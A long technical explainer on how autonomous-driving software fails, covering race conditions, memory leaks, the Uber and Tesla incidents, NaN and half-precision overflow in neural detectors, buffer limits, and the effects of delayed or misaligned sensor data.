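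If the module doesn't crash, it reads the complete new trajectory 0.03 seconds later. A car at 30 metres per second travels 0.9 metres in that time, so one missed stop rarely matters. Recovering from a crash takes much longer, because something has to restart the module. The simple steering module in Autoware's *Task scheduling* avoids the conflict by fetching the latest pose and trajectory messages at the start of each cycle and using only those until it has sent its command.

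### A map released while the robot was using it

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, examined 121 bugs from ten open-source projects. One was a race condition in Nav2's robot localisation module. When a new map arrived, a callback released the old map's memory. A laser scan arriving at the same time triggered another callback, which tried to read the old map, and the module crashed.

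The crash depends on two messages arriving almost together. A robot that loads one map at start-up and keeps it all day will rarely if ever trigger it, while one that changes maps between the floors of a building could trigger it at every change. Even when the messages do arrive almost together, the program may not crash. If the old map's contents are still in memory, the callback may read them correctly or read a mixture of them and other data.

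### Obstacles that the software never forgot

A program can also fail because it never releases memory. Some languages, including C#, have a *garbage collector*, which automatically frees data that the program can no longer reach. It can't free data that the program can still reach but will never need again.

In 2005, a Princeton University team entered a driverless pickup truck in the Grand Challenge, a desert race organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency. The truck shut down after 9.5 miles because of a memory leak, according to Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *2005 DARPA Grand Challenge*. Its software, written in C#, kept a list of detected obstacles and deleted each one from the list after the truck had passed it. But each obstacle had also subscribed to an event, a notification from another part of the program. Team member Bryan Cattle explained that this subscription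 kept every deleted obstacle in memory.

The computer slowed down gradually. In *C# Memory Leak Torpedoed Princeton's DARPA Chances*, nil0lab quotes Cattle as saying that the problem appeared only after 40 minutes to an hour of driving. The car would then stop responding, usually with the accelerator pressed, and drive off into the bush until the team cut the power. *How relational aspects could have helped Princeton win the DARPA challenge* (2007) reports that the memory filled in about 28 minutes. The car would have averaged about 20 miles per hour if it covered the 9.5 miles in that time, so the 28-minute figure may come from the race and the longer one from test drives.

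The team had read its code line by line without finding the fault. After the race, the team found it within minutes using a tool that shows what occupies a program's memory. They added one line to cancel the subscription and then drove the truck for 300 miles over three days. Cattle's account endorses that tool, but the team's own page also says that changing one line fixed the bug.

The defect list by Koopman and Wagner also includes garbage-collection faults that exhaust memory or slow a program down. C++ has no garbage collector, but C++ programs can leak memory in much the same way. Chen and colleagues describe a Nav2 module that kept every request that another module failed to answer, so they piled up. ROS 2's newest executor puts events in a queue with no maximum length, which can keep growing if the process is overloaded, according to the executor's documentation.

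### The pedestrian whose movements Uber's software ignored

Software can also lose track of its surroundings even when no callbacks conflict. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path.

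The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, as the woman's did repeatedly, the software ignored the earlier positions. It treated objects classed as "other", meaning unknown, as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
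| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence of her sideways movement. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Nothing in the NTSB's description depends on thread timing. The software worked as specified, so the same series of classifications would probably have led to the same predictions every time.

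At 2.5 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 miles per hour and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 48 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited both the strength of automatic braking, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly it could build up. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room. When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was too late to stop. The software then suppressed braking for one second, which its designers had intended for emergencies so that the car would not react violently to false alarms.

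Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough, because the software would also have had to give her observed movement more weight than its assumption that a bicycle in a traffic lane follows that lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed failings in Uber's safety management as contributing factors.

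### Tesla's two chips

Data can also become inconsistent between two computers in the same car. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" beta. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives Tesla's account of what followed. The driving computer has two chips, one of which sleeps in some parking modes to save power. After the update, communication between the chips could fail when the car woke from such a mode. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should have.

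This could produce negative velocities for other vehicles, which caused false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. The recall report doesn't explain how irregular processing reversed a velocity, but the software may have used images in the wrong order. A car ahead that is 30.0 metres away in one image and 30.1 metres away in the next is pulling away, but if the software swaps the images, the car seems to be getting closer.

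Drivers reported false braking the next morning. Tesla withdrew the update from cars that hadn't installed it. On cars that had, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking or restored earlier software. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably because a specific sequence of events, waking from a sleep mode, triggered it. Faults that depend on timing are often difficult to reproduce. Tesla began sending out a corrected version on 25 October and recalled 11,704 cars. All but 17 had installed a corrected version by the time Tesla filed the report, and the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

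## What do invalid numbers and wrong sizes do to a neural network?

A perception network doesn't test whether a number is valid or whether the third value of each point really is a height, and its output usually has the same shape whatever the input contains. Ordinary code prepares the input and interprets the output, and many defects arise there. In a lidar detector, the steps are roughly these:

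| Step | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Turns the bytes of a message into points | The code reads a value from the wrong place or as the wrong type |
| Normalising | Scales values to the range the network saw in training | A missing division leaves values 255 times too large |
| Sorting into cells | Groups points by grid cell and summarises each cell | One NaN spoils a cell's average, or a full buffer drops points |
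| Network | Computes scores and boxes | A value exceeds the largest number the format can hold |
| Score threshold | Keeps confident detections | A NaN score fails the test |
| Duplicate removal | Keeps the best of several overlapping boxes | A box with NaN coordinates overlaps nothing |

### One NaN in a lidar scan

Suppose one lidar point on the cyclist has a normal position but a NaN intensity (the strength of the returning pulse). The point passes a position check, and the program puts it in the correct cell with three good points, whose intensities are 12, 15 and 13. The cell's average intensity should be about 13, but the fourth point makes it NaN.

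*FieldRT* (2026) describes a detector for indoor scenes that summarises each cell in six numbers, including the average intensity. Its loader discards every point with a NaN or infinite value before calculating the averages. Without such a filter, a NaN would enter the network.

The first layers are usually *convolutions*. In a typical one, each cell's new value is a weighted sum of its own value and those of its eight neighbours. One NaN cell therefore makes 9 cells NaN after the first layer, 25 after the second and (2n + 1)² after layer n. A weight of zero doesn't stop the spread, because 0 × NaN is NaN. After ten layers, the NaN covers 21 by 21 cells, a square 6.7 metres wide on Autoware's grid of 0.32-metre cells. Some networks spread it faster. The one in *FieldRT* calculates the variance of a whole layer and uses it to weight that layer, so a NaN that got past the loader would reach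 every cell at once.

This assumes that the NaN survives the *activation function* that follows each convolution. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with 0. A programmer can write it in two ways:

```
A:  x > 0 ? x : 0      (if x is above 0, return x, otherwise 0)
B:  x < 0 ? 0 : x      (if x is below 0, return 0, otherwise x)
```

Versions A and B differ only for NaN, which A turns into 0 and B lets through. With version A, the 9 cells around the bad point become 0, and the network loses most of its evidence in a square about a metre wide, which may contain half the cyclist. Every later number is finite, so a check for NaN at the output doesn't detect the fault.

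*FlowFPX* (Allred, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how one operation generates a NaN, others propagate it, and a later one can "kill" it by returning an ordinary number. In one example, the program looks for the largest value in the list 1, 5, NaN, 4. The language's built-in maximum returns NaN. A handwritten loop, which replaces the current maximum unless the next value is less than or equal to it, returns 4. The NaN replaces the 5 and then the 4 replaces the NaN, so the loop loses both the true maximum and any sign of a problem. Lidar networks often take the largest value of each feature among the points in a cell, so their results can also depend on how the maximum is implemented.

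### From one bad location to the whole scene

Many networks turn their raw outputs into scores with *softmax*, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials:

score of class i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

If the raw outputs are 3 for "bicycle", 1 for "car" and 0 for "background", their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. These add up to 23.8, so the score for "bicycle" is 20.1 / 23.8, or 0.84. If the output for "car" is NaN, the sum is NaN, and so are all three scores. Detectors that score each class separately avoid this because a NaN affects only its own class.

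Newer detectors also use softmax inside the network, in *attention* layers. An attention layer compares each possible object with every location in the scene, uses softmax to turn the comparisons into weights, and computes a weighted sum of the information from all locations. If one location contains a NaN, each object's comparison with it is NaN, so softmax makes all of that object's weights NaN. A single bad location can therefore make the detector lose every object in the scene, whereas a convolution would damage only the area around it.

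Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed this pattern in *ATTNChecker* by inserting single faults into the attention layers of four language models during training. A NaN in one entry of the "key" matrix, which holds one row for each location, spread to one column of comparisons and, after softmax, to the whole matrix. An infinity in the same entry also led to NaNs throughout the matrix. The experiments did not include detectors, but attention uses the same arithmetic in both kinds of model.

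### A cyclist with a score of NaN

The code that runs after the network usually keeps a detection if its score exceeds a threshold, for example 0.5. Programmers can write this test in two ways that give different results only when the score is NaN.

| Score | "Keep if score > 0.5" | "Drop if score < 0.5" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 0.20 | Drops | Drops |
| NaN | Drops | Keeps |

With the first version, the cyclist disappears without an error. The object list is still valid but has one fewer entry, as it would if the road were empty. For a speed limit, it was safest to write the check so that NaN failed it. Here, failing the check removes an obstacle, so the code needs a third outcome that reports a fault in the detector.

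The second version keeps the cyclist, but the box probably has NaN coordinates as well. The next step removes duplicates by comparing the overlap of each pair of boxes with a limit, such as 0.2 in *FieldRT*. An overlap of NaN is never greater than the limit, so this step keeps every box with NaN coordinates. If a planner then checks whether the object is less than 10 metres away, the result is "false".

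*feat(lidar_transfusion): add lidar_transfusion 3D detection package* (amadeuszsz, 2024) proposed adding a lidar detector called TransFusion to Autoware. A reviewer found that the detector output 200 NaN objects, the most it could report, whenever the number of occupied grid cells was outside the expected range. This could happen when a taxi's roof lidar was missing, so losing one sensor could make the output useless even if the other lidars were working.

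The reviewer suggested either lowering the minimum or stopping the calculation and reporting an error. amadeuszsz fixed the fault before the code was merged into the main project. Autoware's *lidar transfusion* now permits 5,000 to 60,000 cells.

### Numbers too large for half precision

Engineers usually train networks in single precision (FP32), but vehicles often run them in half precision (FP16), which uses 16 bits per number and makes the calculation faster. FP16 has 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. Its largest finite number is 65,504, and a result that rounds to anything larger becomes infinity.

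| Format | Largest finite number | e^x overflows when x exceeds | Gap between values near 76.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 88.7 | 0.008 mm |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 88.7 | 50 cm |
| FP16 | 65,504 | 11.1 | 6 cm |
| FP8, E4M3 version (8 bits) | 448 | 6.1 | 8 m |

Softmax overflows easily in FP16. For example, if the raw outputs are 12 for "bicycle" and 8 for "car", e^12 is about 162,755, which is too large for FP16 and becomes infinity, while e^8 is about 2,981. The bicycle's score is then ∞/∞, or NaN, and the car's is 2,981/∞, or 0. The threshold test drops both. The bicycle had the higher raw output, and its score overflowed because that output was so high.

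The sum can overflow even if every exponential fits. If three outputs are each 10, their exponentials are each about 22,026 and add up to about 66,000, which exceeds the limit of 65,504. The sum becomes infinity and each score is 22,026/∞, which is 0, so a check for NaN would not detect the fault.

Subtracting the largest output from all of them first fixes this. The scores stay the same, because the subtraction divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The outputs 12 and 8 become 0 and −4, their exponentials are 1 and 0.018, and the bicycle's score is 0.98. Standard libraries do this, but a programmer who writes softmax by hand may not.

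Adding up squares can also cause overflow. *HG-Caffe* (2019), which adapted a neural-network library to half precision (FP16), reported that most overflows occurred while a layer was adding up many values. The brightest value in an ordinary image is 255. Its square, 65,025, just fits in FP16, but the sum of two such squares does not. The library therefore scaled its data before squaring, for example by 1/32 for large values.

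*Layer normalisation*, which attention networks use heavily, subtracts the average from a set of values and divides by their spread. To calculate the spread, it squares each value's distance from the average, so a single distance of 256 overflows in FP16. The spread becomes infinite, and dividing by it turns every finite value into 0. *The RTDETR model is used on DeepStream with FP16 precision*, a forum post, describes an image detector that found no objects after a user converted it to FP16. The user had received a warning about this layer, and the post quotes the advice to run it in FP32. Overflow would explain the missing detections, though the post doesn't prove it was the cause.

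### Engines that build normally and detect nothing

The warning came from TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for turning a trained network into an *engine*, a fast program for a particular GPU. *FlashBEV* (2026) describes TensorRT as widely used for driving perception. Autoware runs both TransFusion and another detector, BEVFusion, in FP16 by default. TensorRT can merge several layers into one GPU program, called a *fused kernel*, and choose among different programs for the same calculation, so the engine's output can differ from the original network's.

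Several developers have reported engines that built without an error but gave useless output:

- The FP16 engine in *FieldRT* produced scores and boxes that were NaN or infinite. The FP32 engine's output stayed finite.
- In *BEVFusion for TensorRT 8.4*, a user built a driving detector on a Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. It detected no objects with TensorRT 8.4 and 22 with version 8.5.
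- In *Model outputting NaNs*, a user's FP16 engine worked with images of 112 by 112 pixels but output NaN at 512 by 512. The larger size worked on a newer GPU. Running the attention calculation in FP32 didn't help, so the cause is uncertain.

In the most detailed report, *TensorRT 10.14 silently produces wrong detection scores for D-FINE (DETR-style) models*, a user ran the same detector on the same 16 images and GPU with two versions of TensorRT and counted the detections scoring at least 0.45. The original network found 215.

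| Precision setting | Version 10.8 | Version 10.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Full FP32 | 215 | 175 |
| Default | 215 | 4 |
| FP16 | 214 | 7 |

TensorRT's test program printed "PASSED" each time. On a single image, the default setting reduced 12 detections to 0 and the highest score from 0.92 to 0.31. These are ordinary finite numbers, so a check for NaN would have missed the failure. A larger version of the detector produced NaN in 21,000 of its 28,800 output values in FP16, but the class numbers were intact.

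Overflow can't explain all the missed detections, because the default setting uses a format with FP32's range but fewer digits, and even full FP32 lost 19% of detections. The user had to change other NVIDIA libraries along with TensorRT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the faulty component. Someone replied that version 10.16 works.

*Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (2026) traced two similar faults to fused kernels. The benchmark compared FP16 engines with the original networks, which estimate distance from a camera image. Most engines for one family of networks differed by 0.25% or less, but one differed by 17.5%, or about 5 metres at a distance of 30 metres. In two other families, the engines gave wrong results until the researchers marked every intermediate result as an output. A developer who inspects the layers this way to find the fault may therefore make it disappear.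 In one case, the researchers fixed the engine by rewriting the attention formula in a mathematically equivalent form.

### Eight-bit integers

Some vehicles run networks with 8-bit integers (INT8), which can be faster still. Before deployment, a developer runs a few sample scans through the network and records the largest absolute value at each layer. This *calibration* sets the step size:

step = largest value / 127

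The engine divides each number by the step, rounds the result and limits it to the range −128 to 127. One extreme value in the samples makes the step larger for every scan the vehicle later processes.

| True value | After rounding, largest sample 100 (step 0.79) | After rounding, largest sample 1,000 (step 7.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 150 | 100 | 149.6 |

*Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT* (Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma, 2026) reports the effect of rounding on PointPillars, a common lidar detector, using a standard set of driving scenes. Average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, fell from 78.49 to 21.43 for cars that were moderately difficult to detect. Retraining the network with the rounding in place raised it to 64.70.

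More calibration data made the detector worse. With 4,096 scans, precision averaged over all classes was almost 24 points lower than with four, because a larger sample was more likely to contain extreme values. Cutting off large values did less harm than rounding values to coarse steps. Keeping only the three most sensitive layers in FP16 brought average precision to 63.84 without retraining, less than a point below the FP32 network. One of those three layers processes the raw lidar points, where the values vary most.

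INT8 also hides invalid numbers, because the conversion turns a NaN into an ordinary integer. An infinite value in the calibration data would make the step permanently infinite, so every normal value would round to 0.

### Why the GPU gives no warning

GPUs lack the error flags of ordinary processors, so programmers must add their own checks (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025, *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*). NVIDIA's GPUs also can't interrupt a program when an invalid operation occurs (Li, Laguna and colleagues, 2023, *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX*). A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and testing every result would cancel much of its speed advantage.

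Developers can use tracking tools during testing instead. BinFPE and GPU-FPX add checks to the compiled GPU program, so they also work on closed-source libraries. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) notes that both tools rely on NVBit, a framework for modifying programs on NVIDIA GPUs. *FloatGuard* (2025) was the first comparable tool for AMD's GPUs. These tools check calculations as they run, so they can catch a NaN that a later ReLU turns into 0. When Allred and colleagues ran GPU-FPX on a simulation of turbulent fluid, it reported three NaNs, one infinity and two divisions by zero.

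Rathnasuriya and colleagues also studied 397 numerical bugs that developers of GPU software had reported and fixed on GitHub between 2020 and mid-2024. NaN or infinity caused 48 of them, and overflow or underflow (a result too small for the format) caused 31. Problems with data types and unsupported operations were much more common, at about 60%. In 179 cases, or 45%, the program gave a wrong result instead of an error message, and 43 of those results were NaN. The researchers searched for words such as "nan" and "overflow", so the sample is better evidence of how these bugs behave than of how common they are. The bugs come from general GPU software, not from vehicles.

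The team then built a tool that finds bugs by varying a function's input and comparing the GPU's result with an ordinary processor's. It reported 226 bugs in 186 mathematical functions, and developers confirmed 60 of them. On NVIDIA's maths library, it reported 84 bugs and GPU-FPX reported 15. However, 48 of the 84 were rounding or data-type errors, which GPU-FPX doesn't check for, and GPU-FPX's results depend on the inputs testers supply, which were random in this comparison. The new tool supports only single and double precision, so it can't test for the FP16 overflows that affect detectors.

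### Scans that exceed the network's limits

Detectors usually reserve GPU memory for a fixed number of points, cells and objects. If the code checks these limits, a dense scan can't overrun the memory, but many programs drop the data that doesn't fit.

The order of the data determines which points the car loses. Suppose a buffer holds 100,000 points and a scan contains 120,000, spread evenly around the car and stored in the order the lidar measured them. The car then loses the last 20,000 points, which cover a sixth of the circle, or 60 degrees. If the software joins the scans of several lidars into one list, the car loses points from the last lidar first. On a GPU, many threads may fill the buffer at the same time, so the program can keep different points each time it processes the same scan, which makes the fault hard to reproduce.

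Autoware's documentation for BEVFusion gives a default buffer size of 2,000,000 points and advises developers to make the buffer large enough for the theoretical maximum number of points. In Autoware.Auto, the program that removes ground points had a similar limit. When a user asked about a higher-resolution lidar, Whitley (2020) replied that it should work but might need new settings, including the maximum size of the output. A car can therefore lose data after a sensor upgrade if nobody changes a configuration file.

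NVIDIA's software for sorting points into cells also reserves space for only a fixed number of points per cell. Dropping a few points from a crowded cell does little harm, since the rest describe the same surface. *FieldRT* avoids this limit by storing only averages and other summaries of all the valid points in a cell. Its measure of density stops increasing at 10 points, but the averages still include any points beyond that.

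### Swapped axes and channels

Input of the wrong shape causes an error in a neural network, but data in the wrong order doesn't if the shape is right. Autoware's detection grid is square, with 480 by 480 cells, and so is the one in *FieldRT*, with 400 by 400. If a programmer swaps the two axes, the network still runs. A cyclist 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left then appears 2 metres ahead and 30 metres to the left, well outside the lane. On a grid of 480 by 400 cells, the same mistake would normally cause an error at once.

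A wrong sign also preserves the shape. *FieldRT* uses two sets of data with different coordinate conventions. For one of them, the loader has to convert camera coordinates, in which x points right and z points forward:

forward = z,  left = −x

Without the minus sign, every object would appear on the wrong side. The mirrored scene would look plausible, and the detector might still score well on a test whose correct answers went through the same faulty conversion.

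Colour images allow more errors of this kind. Some software stores the channels in the order red, green, blue, and some in the order blue, green, red. If the order is wrong, the network receives a red traffic light as blue. Some programs also store the three colours pixel by pixel, while others store them as three separate images. An image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 values either way. If the code changes the stated dimensions without moving the values, the network receives a scrambled picture of the correct size.

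Mismatched data types can cause the same trouble in lidar messages. According to the model card *lidar transfusion*, Autoware's TransFusion requires each point to contain x, y and z as 4-byte decimal numbers, then intensity as a 1-byte integer. Another lidar driver might send the intensity as a 4-byte decimal number in the same place. A program that reads only the first byte would get the least significant part of the number, which is 0 for every whole number up to 65,535. Every point would then seem to have an intensity of 0, so the network would have less information than it had in training.

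TransFusion's developers faced this risk when they made the code faster. The early version could read several point formats. A reviewer asked for a specialised version without the extra branches, and this change made the detector incompatible with other formats. To handle this, amadeuszsz added a start-up check that raises an error and logs the reason if the format is wrong.

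## How much accuracy does learned perception lose when sensor data are late?

A camera image and a lidar scan can both be accurate and still cause detection errors if they were captured at different times. Suppose a cyclist crosses the road at 5 metres per second and the scan is 0.2 seconds older than the image. The laser points then lie a metre behind the cyclist in the image. A network that combines the two may put the cyclist in the wrong place or miss the cyclist.

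### How software pairs images with scans

Cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second and lidars make 10 to 20 scans, so sensor-fusion software has to choose which image belongs with which scan. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe a widely used method, which ROS 2 provides ready-made. For an image with timestamp t, the software finds the recent scan k whose timestamp makes

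gap = |t − tₖ|

smallest. It accepts the pair if the gap is within a tolerance, for example 0.1 seconds. The same rule works in reverse, from a scan to the closest image.

The method pairs data using only the timestamps, so a wrong timestamp can produce a wrong pair. Suppose a camera takes images at 132, 165 and 198 milliseconds. The first two rows below use lidar timestamps from an example by Shahriar and colleagues.

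| Lidar scan | Its timestamp | Closest image | Apparent gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at 163 ms, correct timestamp | 163 ms | 165 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Taken at 163 ms, wrong timestamp | 183 ms | 198 ms | 15 ms | 35 ms |
| Taken half a second earlier, new timestamp | 163 ms | 165 ms | 2 ms | 502 ms |

The software accepts all three pairs. A car crossing at 15 metres per second moves half a metre during the true gap in the second row and 7.5 metres during the true gap in the third. Either an attacker or the clock faults described earlier can cause such errors.

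Correct timestamps don't guarantee a good match either. With a tolerance of 0.1 seconds, the software can pair an image with a scan taken 0.09 seconds apart, and the same car moves 1.35 metres in that time.

### A lidar that is one frame late

Shahriar and colleagues modelled an attacker who changes the timing of sensor data but not the contents. They delayed the camera, the lidar or both by up to five frames and measured the effect on two detectors, using the published weights unchanged. MVXNet ran on KITTI, a set of drives recorded in Germany. KITTI's lidar scans about ten times a second, so one frame is about 0.1 seconds. BEVFusion, which Autoware also offers, ran on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. The table shows average precision.

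| Detector | Object | No delay | Lidar one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | Car | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet | Pedestrian | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet | Cyclist | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion | Car | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion | Pedestrian | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion | Motorcycle | 75.9 | 46.6 |

Delaying the lidar data lowered MVXNet's precision for cars by 88.5%. Delaying the camera data had almost no effect on MVXNet but lowered BEVFusion's precision for cars by 7.4%. When both sensors were one frame late, BEVFusion's precision for cars fell to 9.6.

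A delay of 0.1 seconds can lower precision this much because the scoring is strict. KITTI's usual rule counts a car as detected only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70% of their combined area or volume. If the distance to another car changes by 10 metres per second, a scan 0.1 seconds old puts that car a metre out of place. For a car 4.5 metres long, the overlap is then 3.5 / 5.5, or 64%, which counts as a miss. A planner might still have braked for that box, so a fall of 88.5% in precision doesn't mean that 88.5% of other cars go undetected.

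The BEVFusion result is harder to interpret because the study doesn't specify how long a frame is. The lidar in nuScenes scans 20 times a second, but the dataset has object labels for only two scans a second, so the delay could be 0.05 or 0.5 seconds.

The team also tested MMF-JDT, a network that detects and tracks cars, on KITTI. Delaying the camera by three frames cut its tracking accuracy by 73%, on a measure that penalizes missed cars, false detections and swapped identities. Delaying both sensors by five frames each cut accuracy by only 1.4%, but random delays, which scrambled the order of the data, cut it by 60.5%.

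The score evidently depended on how much the sensors disagreed with each other and hardly at all on how old their data were overall, so the 1.4% figure doesn't show that a uniform delay of half a second is safe.

### From late data to a simulated crash

To check that real software would accept mismatched pairs, Shahriar and colleagues connected four small computers through automotive Ethernet. One replayed camera images, one replayed lidar scans, and one ran fusion software that paired them with a tolerance of 0.1 seconds. The fourth, a malicious computer, advertised itself as the most accurate clock on the network, so the others synchronised to it. It then set the time back by 0.2 seconds every 0.22 seconds. The camera and lidar computers recovered at different moments. The fusion software kept accepting pairs whose timestamps agreed, although the true time gaps between the images and scans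 had risen sharply.

The team also attacked Autoware in a simulation of a Tokyo district. A malicious program recorded lidar scans and resent them with new timestamps, each just before the next genuine scan was due. In one run, the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. Old scans also disrupted localisation, and the car drifted into a kerb.

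These runs show that the failures can happen, but not how often they would happen. Autoware's detector relied mainly on lidar in this simulation, so the crash shows the danger of old scans more than that of mismatched images. The team did not test a real vehicle. The attack also requires access to the car's internal network.

### Delays that nobody intended

The most direct evidence on accidental delay comes from the robotaxi company Zoox. Its lidars and cameras capture data at the same time, but processing and transmission can delay the data from one of them. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) examined a 30-minute log from one Zoox vehicle and found moments when data from the lidar or the camera were one frame (0.1 seconds) late. They chose a busy scene to strain the system, so the log doesn't show how often this happens on a typical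 drive.

They then tested a detector with camera images that were always 0.1 seconds late. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. It counts motorcyclists as cyclists.

| Camera data | Cyclists | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 32.1% | 52.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.1 seconds late | 14.1% | 36.6% | 6.3% |
| Ignored | 30.9% | 52.9% | 30.1% |

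Late camera images reduced the detector's accuracy much more than having no images did. The detector lost almost no accuracy when it ignored the camera, because the lidar and radar supplied most of the information it needed and its training had included missing sensors. Ignoring the lidar reduced accuracy far more.

The score for cars fell by about 31%, compared with 88.5% for MVXNet, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the scores, networks and late sensors differ. Zoox's software also shifts each lidar point to allow for the car's own movement between the scan and the image, which removes part of the error.

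Studies disagree about whether late camera data or late lidar data reduce accuracy more. Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues (2024), in *Sync or Sink?*, found moderate robustness to misaligned images but high sensitivity to misaligned lidar, as Shahriar and colleagues did for detectors. For tracking, *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) reports the opposite of the MMF-JDT result. Delaying lidar data by 0.3 seconds lowered two trackers' robustness scores by nearly 60%, while delaying camera data by the same amount lowered them by 10% to 20%. The answer seems to depend on the network, so developers need to test their own networks with each sensor delayed in turn.

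A sensor can also get stuck and repeat an old frame. According to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), accuracy falls in proportion to the share of stuck frames. The camera-and-lidar version of TransFusion was robust to stuck images but lost accuracy faster than the other fusion networks when the lidar got stuck.

Smaller timing errors are common even in research datasets. *CATS-V2V* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews datasets that combine sensors on several vehicles or at the roadside. Their timing errors typically exceed 20 milliseconds, enough to misplace an object by 40 centimetres at a relative speed of 72 kilometres per hour. Several of these datasets match images to scans by the closest timestamp.

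### The road changes while the network computes

Even when sensor data are perfectly synchronized, the network's output is delayed because processing takes time. Ordinary benchmarks don't account for this delay, since they compare the output for an image with the objects in that same image, however long the computation took.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a test that counts the delay. At each moment t, the benchmark takes the latest output that the software has finished and compares it with the true scene at t:

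streaming error = L(true scene at t, latest output finished before t)

If a detector takes 0.2 seconds per image and starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last, each result is 0.2 seconds old when it appears and nearly 0.4 seconds old when the next one replaces it. The box it draws around a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second is therefore between 1 and 2 metres behind the cyclist's true position.

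On video from two US cities, average precision fell from 38.0 to 6.2 when the scoring accounted for processing delay. Better scheduling, tracking and forecasting of each object's movement raised it to 17.8. It reached only 20.3 in a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, because extra processors let the software start on each image as soon as it arrives but don't shorten the time each image takes.

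Waiting for a new image before starting the detector can sometimes make its output more current on average. Suppose images arrive every 100 milliseconds and the detector takes 180 milliseconds to process each one. If it always starts at once on the newest image, that image may be up to 80 milliseconds old, and the output in use is on average 310 milliseconds old. If the detector instead waits 20 milliseconds after each run for a new image, the average age falls to 280 milliseconds, although it produces fewer results.

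According to *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), a detector that finishes each image before the next one arrives only has to predict the objects' positions one frame ahead.

Many vehicle computers are slower than that. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tested camera-based detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin, where the detectors processed only two or three images a second. The team compared several ways of filling the gaps between results.

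| Method | Average precision, counting delay |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last result | 0.304 |
| Move each object at its estimated velocity | 0.331 |
| Speed up the network with TensorRT | 0.334 |
| Predict each object's path with a small extra network | 0.353 |

Simple velocity calculations helped almost as much as a faster engine. The best method still reached only about 80% of the score the detector achieved when delay wasn't counted.

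TIER IV, which started Autoware, has proposed its own measures, which combine a detector's precision with its delay and its effect on planning. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two detectors, one with a precision of 60.0 that takes 100 milliseconds and one with a precision of 61.0 that takes 500. The second ranks higher on precision alone, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres in the extra 400 milliseconds.

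### Driving models that answer late

Delay matters more when a large network also controls the car's movements. *Vision-language-action models* take images and written instructions as input and output movements or a path. Many are based on language models with billions of parameters, which are slow to run.

LMDrive, one such model, takes 89 milliseconds per decision on a consumer graphics card, but the driving simulator CARLA advances in 50-millisecond steps. LMDrive therefore decides at every second step and repeats its previous command in between. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) split the work between the large model, which updates a stored summary of the scene five times a second, and a small network, which combines this summary with the newest image at every step. To measure how much fresh commands help, the team ran the same small network at two rates.

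| Result | New command every 100 ms | New command every 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of route completed | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Departures from the route, per km | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Red-light violations, per km | 10.4 | 6.9 |
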